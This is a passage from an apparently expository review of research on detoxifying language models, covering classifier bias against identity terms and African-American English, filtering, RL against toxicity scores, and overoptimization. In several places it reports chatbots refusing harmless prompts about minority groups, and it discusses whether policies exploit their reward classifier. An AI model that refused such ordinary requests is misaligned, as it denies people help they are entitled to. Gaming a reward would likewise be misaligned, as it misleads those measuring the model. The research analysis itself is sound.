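The change of domain is a weaker explanation for the identity terms, since words like "Muslim" and "gay" are common in online comments. But the comparison isn't clean, because the tweets with identity terms came straight from Twitter while the white-aligned ones had been translated. Xu and colleagues also don't report how their own classifiers scored the tweets, and rely instead on earlier evidence that toxicity classifiers in general give such text inflated scores. That evidence is strong, and biased labels are probably a large part of the cause, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the change of domain.

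A more direct test is to remove the correlation and retrain. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, using a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies. The researchers trained three older language models on the full data and on a version without the examples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms.

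| Model | Refusals of safe prompts, full data | Refusals of safe prompts, filtered data | Refusals of unsafe prompts, full data | Refusals of unsafe prompts, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

After the filtering, GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts. They also refused fewer unsafe ones, so part of the change is a general loss of caution, but refusals of safe prompts fell proportionally more. Pythia did not follow this pattern. A second test put each identity term into the same set of prompts about discrimination, and refusal rates differed widely between groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Filtering lowered the rate for almost all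 the terms. The experiment measured refusals by chatbots, not perplexity on tweets, but it shows that associations in the training data can cause a model to avoid harmless identity terms.

### A reward model that also learns to recognize identities

If the fault lies in the classifier, a less biased classifier should reduce the damage. Xu and colleagues suggested better labels, or training methods that tolerate biased labels, but cited *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) as evidence that such methods were still far from perfect. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2022), Faal, Schmitt and Yu tried to train a less biased classifier and then used it as a reward for reinforcement learning, a method they called Reinforce-Detoxify.

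The researchers' reward model is a version of BERT, a neural network often used to classify text. They trained it on six tasks, using Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments. One task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and another is to identify the kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four are to recognize mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. All six tasks use the same network, except that each has its own output layer.

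Training the network to identify separately whether a comment is about Muslims, for example, is meant to make it less likely to classify such comments as toxic for that reason alone. This is not guaranteed to work, because the toxicity output can use any information in the shared network, and the extra tasks make information about identity more accessible.

The reward used only the toxicity output. The policy, a small version of GPT-2, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 20 tokens. The program compared each continuation's reward with the reward for the text GPT-2 would produce by always choosing its most probable word. It then made continuations that scored above this baseline more likely, and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, limited how much each update could change the model.

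Faal and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient β that started at 0.1 and was adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 18 nats, a text written by the trained model is typically about 66 million (e^18) times as probable under that model as under the original. Over 20 tokens, that is a factor of about 2.5 per token, which allows the model to change considerably.

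Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, to test the policy on prompts about social groups. They used Perspective to measure toxicity over 20 continuations per prompt, and measured the perplexity of the generated text.

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, DAPT | Toxicity probability, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
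|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.298 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.248 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.209 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.304 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell to nearly zero for every group, and perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's except on religion, where it rose by a third. That increase is uncertain because the paper gives the same GPT-2 perplexity, 71.18, for women and for religions, which may be a copying error.

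These results do not show that the repair worked. Xu and colleagues found that the models had become less useful for text by and about minorities, but Faal and colleagues describe the problem as increased toxicity on prompts about minorities. They write that a detoxified model should be able to cover topics related to minority groups, but they didn't count how often the policy's continuations stay on the group in the prompt. A policy that answered every prompt about Islam with fluent, non-toxic text on an unrelated subject would do well on both measures in the table. They also didn't measure the policy's perplexity on human text about these groups, or test it on African-American English.

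The study's sample outputs are too few to show whether the trained policy avoids writing about minorities, but they are not reassuring. Given "Two Asian girls are talking about", the policy continued with a film, its studio and the "key players in the project". It did keep writing about the Black woman in another prompt, giving her a large family. Several other continuations drift towards business, with budgets, team management and growing companies.

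There is also no direct evidence that the reward model was less biased. Learning six tasks instead of one raised its precision at detecting toxicity from 0.83 to 0.89 and its recall from 0.71 to 0.90, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer toxic comments overall. However, Faal and colleagues did not report false alarms separately for each group mentioned in the comments. They also did not train a policy against the single-task classifier for comparison, so the lower toxicity could have come from reinforcement learning alone, whatever the reward model's bias.

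When they repeated the training without the KL penalty, the samples broke down. "I see a Black woman with" was followed by "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with", repeating in a loop. The Asian girls' conversation became a government announcement followed by one repeated fragment of a word. The reward model could recognize identities, but that gave it no way to penalize such text. The KL penalty had apparently kept the policy's output readable.

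### Whether newer models still avoid these subjects

Later work suggests that large language models, which developers now often use to judge text, including its toxicity, misjudge African-American English as the early classifiers did. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 20 messages in both dialects with identical content. Eighteen labeled the African-American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was nine percentage points.

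The reward models used to train chatbots show a less consistent bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of chatbot replies. When a program translated the text into African-American English, the models were less accurate at picking the reply marked as better in the dataset, by four percentage points on average. All 17 also scored mainstream English replies higher, even when the user had written in the dialect. The study also used 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them the tweets and translations that Xu and colleagues had used. On these, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African-American English. Some of the penalty on the machine-translated text may therefore be for awkward translation. The tweets also lacked the user prompt that reward models are normally given, so neither test establishes how a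 chatbot trained against these models would treat the dialect.

Chatbots often avoid identity terms by refusing to answer, and refusals are easier to count than changes of subject. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, using the harmless BOLD prompts among others. Refusals of the BOLD prompts have almost disappeared from the Llama family. Llama-2-7B refused 8.87% of them, Llama-3-8B 2.80%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.53%, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only 0.01%.

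Models also refused harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a harder dataset of machine-written statements about social groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused only 3.3% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, compared with 17.1% for Llama-3-8B, and it complied with harmful prompts no more often. A model can therefore refuse less harmless text about minorities without accepting more abuse. Al Hasan and Biswas did not test proprietary models.

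Models can avoid identity terms even when asked to remove abuse. For *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Im, Yuan and Färber asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts politely. Posts that mentioned nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refused posts as among all the posts, and posts that mentioned religion were 1.49 times as common. The models also refused the more toxic posts more often, so some of this difference may reflect how abusive the posts about each group were.

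Refusal rates don't show whether a model answers but leaves the group out, and the evidence on Reinforce-Detoxify has the same gap. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring this omission by examining which identities appear in text generated by GPT models. Content combining several identities became rarer overall between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but the share of it that referred to LGBTQ+ people rose from 18.6% to 64.4%. That increase doesn't fit the idea that safety training erases every group that toxicity classifiers misjudge. However, GPT-4 also differs from GPT-2 in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

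## DeepMind's 2021 study: near-zero scores and the human raters who disagreed

Xu and colleagues had asked crowdworkers which of two texts was less toxic, which does not show how much toxicity remains. In the DeepMind study from September 2021, Welbl and colleagues combined several detoxification methods, brought the toxicity scores close to zero, and had people rate each text separately. The raters agreed that the models had become less toxic, but they disagreed with most of the remaining high scores.

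### Filtering, selection and steering combined

The language model had 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about as many as the largest GPT-2. It was trained on C4, a collection of web pages that was already fairly clean because its makers had removed pages containing words from a list of insults, slurs and obscenities. Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents.

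The researchers trained the model from scratch on all of C4, and again on versions without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. They note that content moderation calls for much higher thresholds, between 0.7 and 0.9. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. Fewer than 1% of those had scored 0.5 or more, so Perspective had rated almost all of them more likely harmless than toxic.

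Welbl and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on Civil Comments to select among finished outputs, so that they would not be using Perspective both to choose the texts and to grade them. The classifier reached an accuracy of 96.8%, but a program that called every comment harmless would already be right about 92% of the time. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 8% of the comments in that dataset are toxic.

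The third method was PPLM. The table gives Perspective's verdict on the main combinations, with the best earlier result in the first row.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with PPLM (Gehman and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Unfiltered model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
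| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Unfiltered model with PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Unfiltered model with BERT selection | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Filtered at 0.05, with BERT selection | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Filtered at 0.05, with BERT selection and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The toxicity probability was 6 times lower on toxic prompts and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones than in Gehman and colleagues' result. The second factor is imprecise because the 0.01 it is based on is rounded. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which gives a factor between 11 and 34. The earlier experiment also used a different base model and drew only 10 continuations per prompt.

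The unfiltered model is a better baseline. If the 25 continuations are independent, its toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 44, and a probability of 0.01 corresponds to about one in 2,500. Without a prompt, the combination of all three methods scored 0.00. In a summary on DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues suggested that they had "exhausted this metric".

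### What the raters judged

The researchers prepared 300 texts for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. The raters saw a prompt and a continuation of up to 100 tokens, cut at the end of a sentence. They chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure".

Raters were instructed to rate only the continuation, but in the context of the prompt. If the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the model adds "in nice houses", the continuation counts as toxic, although those words are harmless by themselves. Perspective scored the continuation without the prompt, so it would miss such cases.

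A random sample of detoxified text would contain almost no high scores. The researchers therefore drew 15% of their sample from each of the two upper quarters of Perspective's scale and 35% from each of the lower two, then weighted the ratings to correct for this sampling. They limited the number of high-scoring texts to protect the raters. Even so, about 62% of the raters said at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

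Agreement between raters was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the unfiltered model's texts. Raters disagreed partly because the instructions didn't specify how to rate some cases, such as sarcasm, quoted abuse and neutral reports of violence. A sentence about a man killed by a motorbike received three ratings of "not toxic", two of "toxic" and two of "not sure".

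Despite this noise, average toxicity ratings from humans fell along with the average Perspective score, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. This is the study's best evidence that detoxification reduced abuse and not only the Perspective score.

### Why most of the remaining high scores were false alarms

The human raters and Perspective disagreed about the few continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75. As the researchers applied stronger detoxification, the average toxicity rating humans gave these texts dropped to near zero, but their average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85. After the strongest treatments, most of the texts that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were false positives.

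This can happen without any change in the classifier's accuracy on harmless text. Suppose a model writes 10,000 harmless texts and 250 toxic ones, and a classifier flags 1% of the harmless texts and 80% of the toxic ones. It flags 100 harmless and 200 toxic texts, so a third of its flags are false. If detoxification then removes 240 of the toxic texts, the classifier still flags 100 harmless texts but only 8 toxic ones, so 93% of its flags are false. The share rises because the model writes fewer toxic texts, not because it has learned to trick the classifier.

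A rise in false alarms, which are high scores for text that people find harmless, therefore doesn't show that a model has exploited its classifier. An exploited classifier gives low scores to text that people find toxic. A model that learned to write "idiiot" would have low scores but poor human ratings, and Welbl and colleagues found that scores and ratings improved together. Among continuations of toxic prompts, even scores below 0.25 still correlated with the raters' judgments, at 0.32 for the unfiltered model and 0.59 for the most strictly filtered one.

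For scores above 0.75, the same correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.13. A quarter of the 300 texts in each setting came from toxic prompts and 15% from the top of the scale, so each of these two correlations is probably based on about a dozen texts. When the researchers combined all three methods, they found only three texts for the top band. The finding that false alarms became the majority is plausible, but the estimates for individual settings are rough.

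High Perspective scores were also unreliable before anyone detoxified a model. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey study, found that when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of participants agreed.

Because of the false alarms, further optimization could remove more harmless text than toxic text. In the invented example, eliminating the last 108 flagged texts would remove 8 toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. Welbl and colleagues therefore questioned whether lowering scores further would reduce toxicity or only worsen the side effects.

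### Beer, bassoons and the word "gay"

In the published false alarms, Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, and 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale. Welbl and colleagues offer no explanation, but five of their seven examples contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and the classifier was probably reacting to those letters. A sixth example advertises music software called "Idiot B+".

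Other false alarms involve identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model filtered at 0.05. For "muslim" the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

These percentages do not show that the filtered model wrote "gay" more often. Assuming independence, the toxicity probabilities for short and long continuations suggest that the share of continuations with high scores fell by a factor of between 3 and 11. The proportion of those high-scoring continuations containing "gay" rose about sevenfold. The number of high-scoring texts with the word therefore fell by perhaps a third or may even have risen, while most other high-scoring texts disappeared. This fits the base-rate explanation, in which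 false alarms remain as real abuse becomes rarer.

Jigsaw had already tried to correct this error. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective's first and sixth toxicity models on artificial sentences and estimated how often a harmless sentence containing "gay" would score lower than a toxic sentence that did not mention that identity. The figure rose from 57% with the first model to 84% with the sixth. On real comments, the improvement was much smaller across all lengths than for short comments alone. Welbl and colleagues add that Jigsaw optimized its corrections for higher score ranges, so they may not help much when a filter uses a threshold of 0.05.

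### A second classifier as a check

Perspective played no part in selecting continuations with BERT, so its scores can test whether the selected texts only exploited BERT's quirks. The toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic ones. Exploitation alone should have improved these scores little. Both final probabilities were lower than those for the strictest training filter, even though that filter used Perspective itself.

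The raters' judgments support the same conclusion. BERT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on the unfiltered model's texts and at 0.62 on the texts BERT selected. If the selection had heavily exploited BERT's mistakes, BERT should have agreed less with the raters on the texts it selected. With only four draws per prompt, though, the selection had limited opportunity to find those mistakes.

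The results for Perspective are harder to interpret. Its correlation with the raters fell from 0.49 to 0.30 after the strictest training filter, which would make sense if the filter had removed mainly the abuse that Perspective recognizes. But the correlation also fell to 0.35 after selection with BERT, and was 0.49 again when all three methods were combined.

In the main results, the researchers did not use a held-out classifier to evaluate the models trained on filtered data. They chose Perspective as the filter because it most closely matched their evaluation measure. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this kind of circular evaluation, in which a classifier's errors affect the training data and then go unnoticed when the same classifier scores the model.

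BERT was not a fully independent check either, because the people who labelled Civil Comments followed the rating guidelines that Jigsaw had published for Perspective. PPLM's classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Jigsaw had also annotated, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. Perspective's training data also came from online discussions. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version trained on 38 million human-labelled records, drawn from comments that users had sent to the service.

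The shared source matters because the classifiers can learn the same false associations. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of the comments in Civil Comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% overall. For a classifier trained on this dataset, such a mention alone multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 4.6. The BERT filter accepted a text immediately only if it scored below 0.01, and it would probably be hard for a harmless text about gay people to score that low. Perspective's approval of the selected texts can rule out errors peculiar to BERT, but not errors that both classifiers learned.

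### What strict filtering cost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage to the models by their loss on human-written text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. They also tested the models on LAMBADA, where a model must use the wider context of a passage to predict its last word.

| Model | Loss on C4 | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
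|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter raised perplexity from 10.7 to 14.3, about the level of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. On LAMBADA, the filtered model did clearly worse than the smaller unfiltered model.

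Much of the higher loss is intended, because a detoxified model should assign low probability to abusive text. On the most toxic documents, the loss rose by 0.9, so the average token became about 2.5 times less probable. The increase of 0.17 on the least toxic documents is harder to justify. It appeared almost entirely at the last step, when the threshold dropped from 0.1 to 0.05.

Tightening the filter from 0.1 to 0.05 also brought diminishing returns. It cut the toxicity probability on toxic prompts by a further 0.15 but lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 9 percentage points, whereas filtering at 0.2 had cut the probability by 0.24 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This is a mild form of the pattern expected from overoptimization, although it can occur without any exploitation of the classifier.

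A smaller training set could also explain some of the loss, since only 22% of the documents passed the strictest filter. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, which suggests that the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount. The study did not include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would have separated the two effects.

Filtering also made the model slightly less useful for recognizing abuse. PPLM's toxicity classifier works from the language model's internal state, and its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the researchers built it on the most strictly filtered model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) confirmed this trade-off with another model and a second collection of text, the Pile. Filtering out toxic documents made the model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Filtering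 for quality made the model write more toxic text, so discarding documents does not in itself reduce toxicity.

### Raters saw almost no loss of quality

The higher loss did not make the writing visibly worse. Raters also judged whether each continuation was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The unfiltered model averaged 0.98 out of 1 for grammar, 0.98 for comprehensibility and 0.92 for consistency. The model filtered at 0.05 averaged 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. Adding BERT selection lowered grammar and consistency by 0.01 each, and also adding PPLM raised consistency to 0.94.

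PPLM's results look better than they should because raters never saw its most repetitive outputs, which were the most likely to earn a bad rating. The researchers removed these before the human evaluation. For each continuation, they calculated the share of single words, word pairs and three-word sequences that were distinct, and discarded the text if the average was below 0.5.

This objection does not apply to the models that used only filtering or selection. Their ratings are good evidence that detoxification need not make text ungrammatical or incoherent, but an average close to 1 makes differences between models hard to detect. The questions also could not be used to tell whether a model had become blander or narrower across many texts.

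One published pair of continuations shows what such a rating might miss. The prompt ends with "the 99% will be", an apparent reference to economic inequality. The unfiltered model continued with "out. They'll be the losers." and scored 0.71 for toxicity. The strictly filtered model wrote that the 99% would be "able to get the Apple Watch as well" and went on about Apple's software, scoring 0.08. The second continuation is readable, but it turns a political remark into consumer news. A single chosen example can't show how often this happened, and the average consistency rating suggests it was not common.

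### Larger losses for women and minority groups

The researchers also compared how much filtering raised the loss on text about different groups, using Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more for sentences about Hispanic, Asian and African Americans than for those about European Americans.

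Filtering affected Hispanic Americans most, even though the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering therefore introduced a bias here rather than enlarging an existing one.

To compare dialects, Welbl and colleagues used 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in white-aligned English. Real tweets avoid the artificial style of the translations that Xu and colleagues had used, but the two sets may differ in subject as well as dialect.

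The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African-American English than on white-aligned English, 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. One likely reason is that only about 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, and Perspective often gives the dialect high scores. In the test set, 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English. A filter that rejects everything above 0.05 probably removes many of the few documents in the dialect.

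When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores differed from the human ratings. After the strictest filtering, Perspective's toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for the others. Human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. With 100 texts per model and dialect, the test could have missed a small difference, but the ratings do not support Perspective's ranking. A researcher who relied on the scores alone might have filtered more strictly to close a gap that the raters did not notice, and so removed more of the dialect.

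### How a biased filter can keep the loss low

Loss can expose the bias of a training filter, but it can almost completely miss the bias of a filter that works on finished texts. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a simple filter that draws a text x from the model, accepts it with probability c(x), and otherwise draws again. The filtered model then gives x the probability

p_filtered(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

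where p(x) is the original probability and Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. Z can't exceed 1. If the filter accepts every text with at least some minimum probability ε, it follows that

p_filtered(x) ≥ ε × p(x)

Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, shows that filtering can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n.

If a filter accepts every text about men but only a quarter of the texts about women, then ε = 0.25. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(0.25)/100, or about 0.014. That is roughly a twentieth of the 0.29 increase that the strictest training filter caused on C4. But if the model originally wrote about men and women equally often, four out of five of its filtered texts would be about men.

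With ε = 0.00000001, the filter almost never lets a text about women through, but it raises the loss per token by at most 0.18 on a 100-token text and 0.018 on a 1,000-token text. The increase is small because the filter accepts or rejects the whole text at once, and the calculation spreads the resulting loss over every token. Methods such as GeDi change the probability of each word, so the increase in loss from avoiding a dialect can accumulate throughout a text and become clearly visible.

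The exact bound does not cover selecting the best of four texts, because a text with a very bad score has almost no chance of being selected. The researchers instead used the scores themselves to calculate upper limits on the rise in loss for that method. On the BOLD sentences, the loss rose by at most 0.12 for male actors, 0.13 for female actors, and 0.09 to 0.12 for the ethnic groups. These small, similar numbers don't show that BERT treated the groups fairly.

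The same problem can affect training filters. If a new model learned to imitate a biased filter's output perfectly, it would have the same bias and the same small increase in loss. The large gaps that Welbl and colleagues measured are therefore evidence of harm, but a small gap would not have ruled it out. Detecting that kind of bias requires counting what the model writes about each group.

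## GPT-2 trained against the Perspective API: PPO and Quark (2022)

The DeepMind researchers relied mainly on filtering documents and choosing among at most four finished texts, which gave the language model little chance to adapt to a classifier. In 2022, Lu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained GPT-2 Large directly on Perspective's scores for its own writing, using two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and their own Quark. On RealToxicityPrompts, both methods brought toxicity scores far below those of earlier steering methods, and the text stayed close to normal. The writing deteriorated badly only in a variant of Quark that trained solely on the texts Perspective rated least toxic.

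### How Quark learns from ranked texts

Quark adds five new symbols, called reward tokens, to GPT-2's vocabulary. Each stands for one level of reward, from worst to best. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes continuations of 85,000 training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Perspective scores each continuation, and the reward is one minus the toxicity score. The program adds the texts to a pool that also keeps those from earlier rounds.
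3. The program sorts the pool by reward, divides it into five equal groups (quantiles), and labels each text with its group's reward token.
4. The policy trains on all five groups equally. Given a reward token and a prompt, it learns to predict the continuation, as in ordinary language-model training. A KL term keeps its predictions close to GPT-2's.
5. For the next round, the program puts the best group's token in front of every prompt, so the policy writes what it has learned to associate with high reward.

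After training, Quark always generates text using the highest-reward token. But the policy has also learned to produce low-reward text, and would do so if given the lowest-reward token. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the unwanted tokens before releasing such a model.

PPO does not use such labels. It usually relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward and on extra rules to limit the size of each update. Quark needs neither because it only trains the model to predict text.

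The two methods also use the KL divergence in opposite directions. PPO's penalty is based on KL(π ‖ π₀), which is large when the policy π writes things the original model π₀ would not. Quark uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is large when the policy stops writing things the original would. Suppose GPT-2 gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the policy shifts to 0.99 and 0.01. PPO's divergence is 0.64, and Quark's is 1.61. If the policy drops the second word entirely, PPO's divergence rises only to 0.69, but Quark's becomes infinite. Quark's version should preserve variety better, although Lu and colleagues gave it a small weight, β = 0.05.

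### Low scores with nearly normal text

Lu and colleagues tested both policies on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used to compare steering methods, and on prompts for short stories. The table also includes DAPT, a version of GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues trained further on the 2% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic in an open replica of GPT-2's training data. "Distinct word pairs" is the number of different two-word sequences among a prompt's continuations, divided by the length of the text.

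| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Toxicity probability, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.610 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.363 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

GPT-2's baseline perplexity is uncertain because Lu and colleagues list it as 11.31, while Liu and colleagues had reported 25.45. If Lu and colleagues remeasured GPT-2 with the method they used for their own policies, 11.31 is the right baseline, and perplexity rose by 10% for Quark and 26% for PPO. If 25.45 is the right baseline, both policies roughly halved perplexity, which would mean that their text had become much more predictable. The lower baseline is plausible, since a later study measured 9.58 for GPT-2 Large, though on longer continuations.

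Human raters saw no loss of quality. They judged Quark more fluent than GPT-2 in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 19%. They judged it more topical in 22% and less topical in 14%. Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier therefore does not always make a model's writing worse, even though it optimizes the score much harder than filtering or selection does.

The scores are weaker evidence because Perspective provided both the reward and the measurement. Even on new test prompts, the policy could have improved its scores by avoiding harmless subjects that Perspective wrongly penalizes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, but they did not test the models on African-American English or count how often the outputs mention minority groups.

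Judging by the few published samples, Quark's writing may be blander than GPT-2's. GPT-2 continued the prompt "At the same time, 37 percent say they" with support for Trump's border wall, while Quark continued it with support for a state Senate candidate. But Quark did not avoid the subject of Muslims. It continued "The reason why the Muslims were unable to" with "establish the first city in North Africa" and blamed a lack of infrastructure.

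### Collapse when the policy learns only from its best texts

Quark is always prompted for text from the best group, so Lu and colleagues tested whether training on the other four groups helps. They changed one part of Quark at a time and measured the results on a separate set of validation prompts. They ran too few repetitions to report error bars, so small differences may be noise.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Distinct three-word sequences |
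|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Quark | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Without the KL term | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Best group only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Best group only, without reward tokens | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on the best group alone more than halved the toxicity probability but nearly halved the share of distinct word pairs. If continuations are independent, a toxicity probability of 0.035 corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 700, and 0.014 to about one in 1,800. The policy therefore avoided less than one additional toxic continuation per thousand, while its text became much less varied and fluent. This is a clear case of overoptimization by automatic measures, though no human raters judged this version.

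Distinct three-word sequences fell much less than distinct pairs, and perplexity rose. The collapsed policy may therefore have been combining a small stock of word pairs in odd ways, but Lu and colleagues published no samples from this version that could confirm it. If the policy had repeated whole sentences or become stuck in a loop, distinct three-word sequences should have fallen about as much as pairs, and perplexity would probably have gone down.

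Lu and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting to the texts in the best group. Their training settings make this plausible. They trained for 8,000 steps of 128 texts each and generated new texts 16 times, or once every 500 steps. If the first pool has one text per prompt, its best group has 17,000 texts. In the next 500 steps, the restricted version would draw 64,000 examples from this group, going through it almost four times. Full Quark would draw only 12,800 examples from it and the rest from the other groups, which also contain ordinary, varied text that the same network must keep predicting.

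Ranking makes the problem worse because it ignores how small the differences in score are. Even after nearly all the abuse is gone, one fifth of the pool is still labeled "best", and the texts just above and below that cutoff are usually both harmless.

Repeated selection can then amplify a small preference. Suppose 2% of a policy's texts contain a bland phrase, and a text with the phrase is twice as likely to reach the best group as one without it. If each new policy copied only the best group of the latest texts, the odds of the phrase would double every round. It would appear in about 40% of texts after five rounds and 95% after ten. Quark's pool also keeps old texts, which slows this.

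Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a similar loop mathematically. In each round, a model produces several samples, someone picks one with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model trains only on the picks. With a large number of samples per pick, one round changes the probability of a text x from p(x) to

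p(x) × exp(reward of x) / average of exp(reward)

After t rounds, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(t × reward), up to a constant factor. This is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards the maximum and its variance shrinks to zero, leaving only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. If each round also includes samples from a fixed reference model, the reward still rises above its starting level, but the trained model's divergence from the reference stays bounded.

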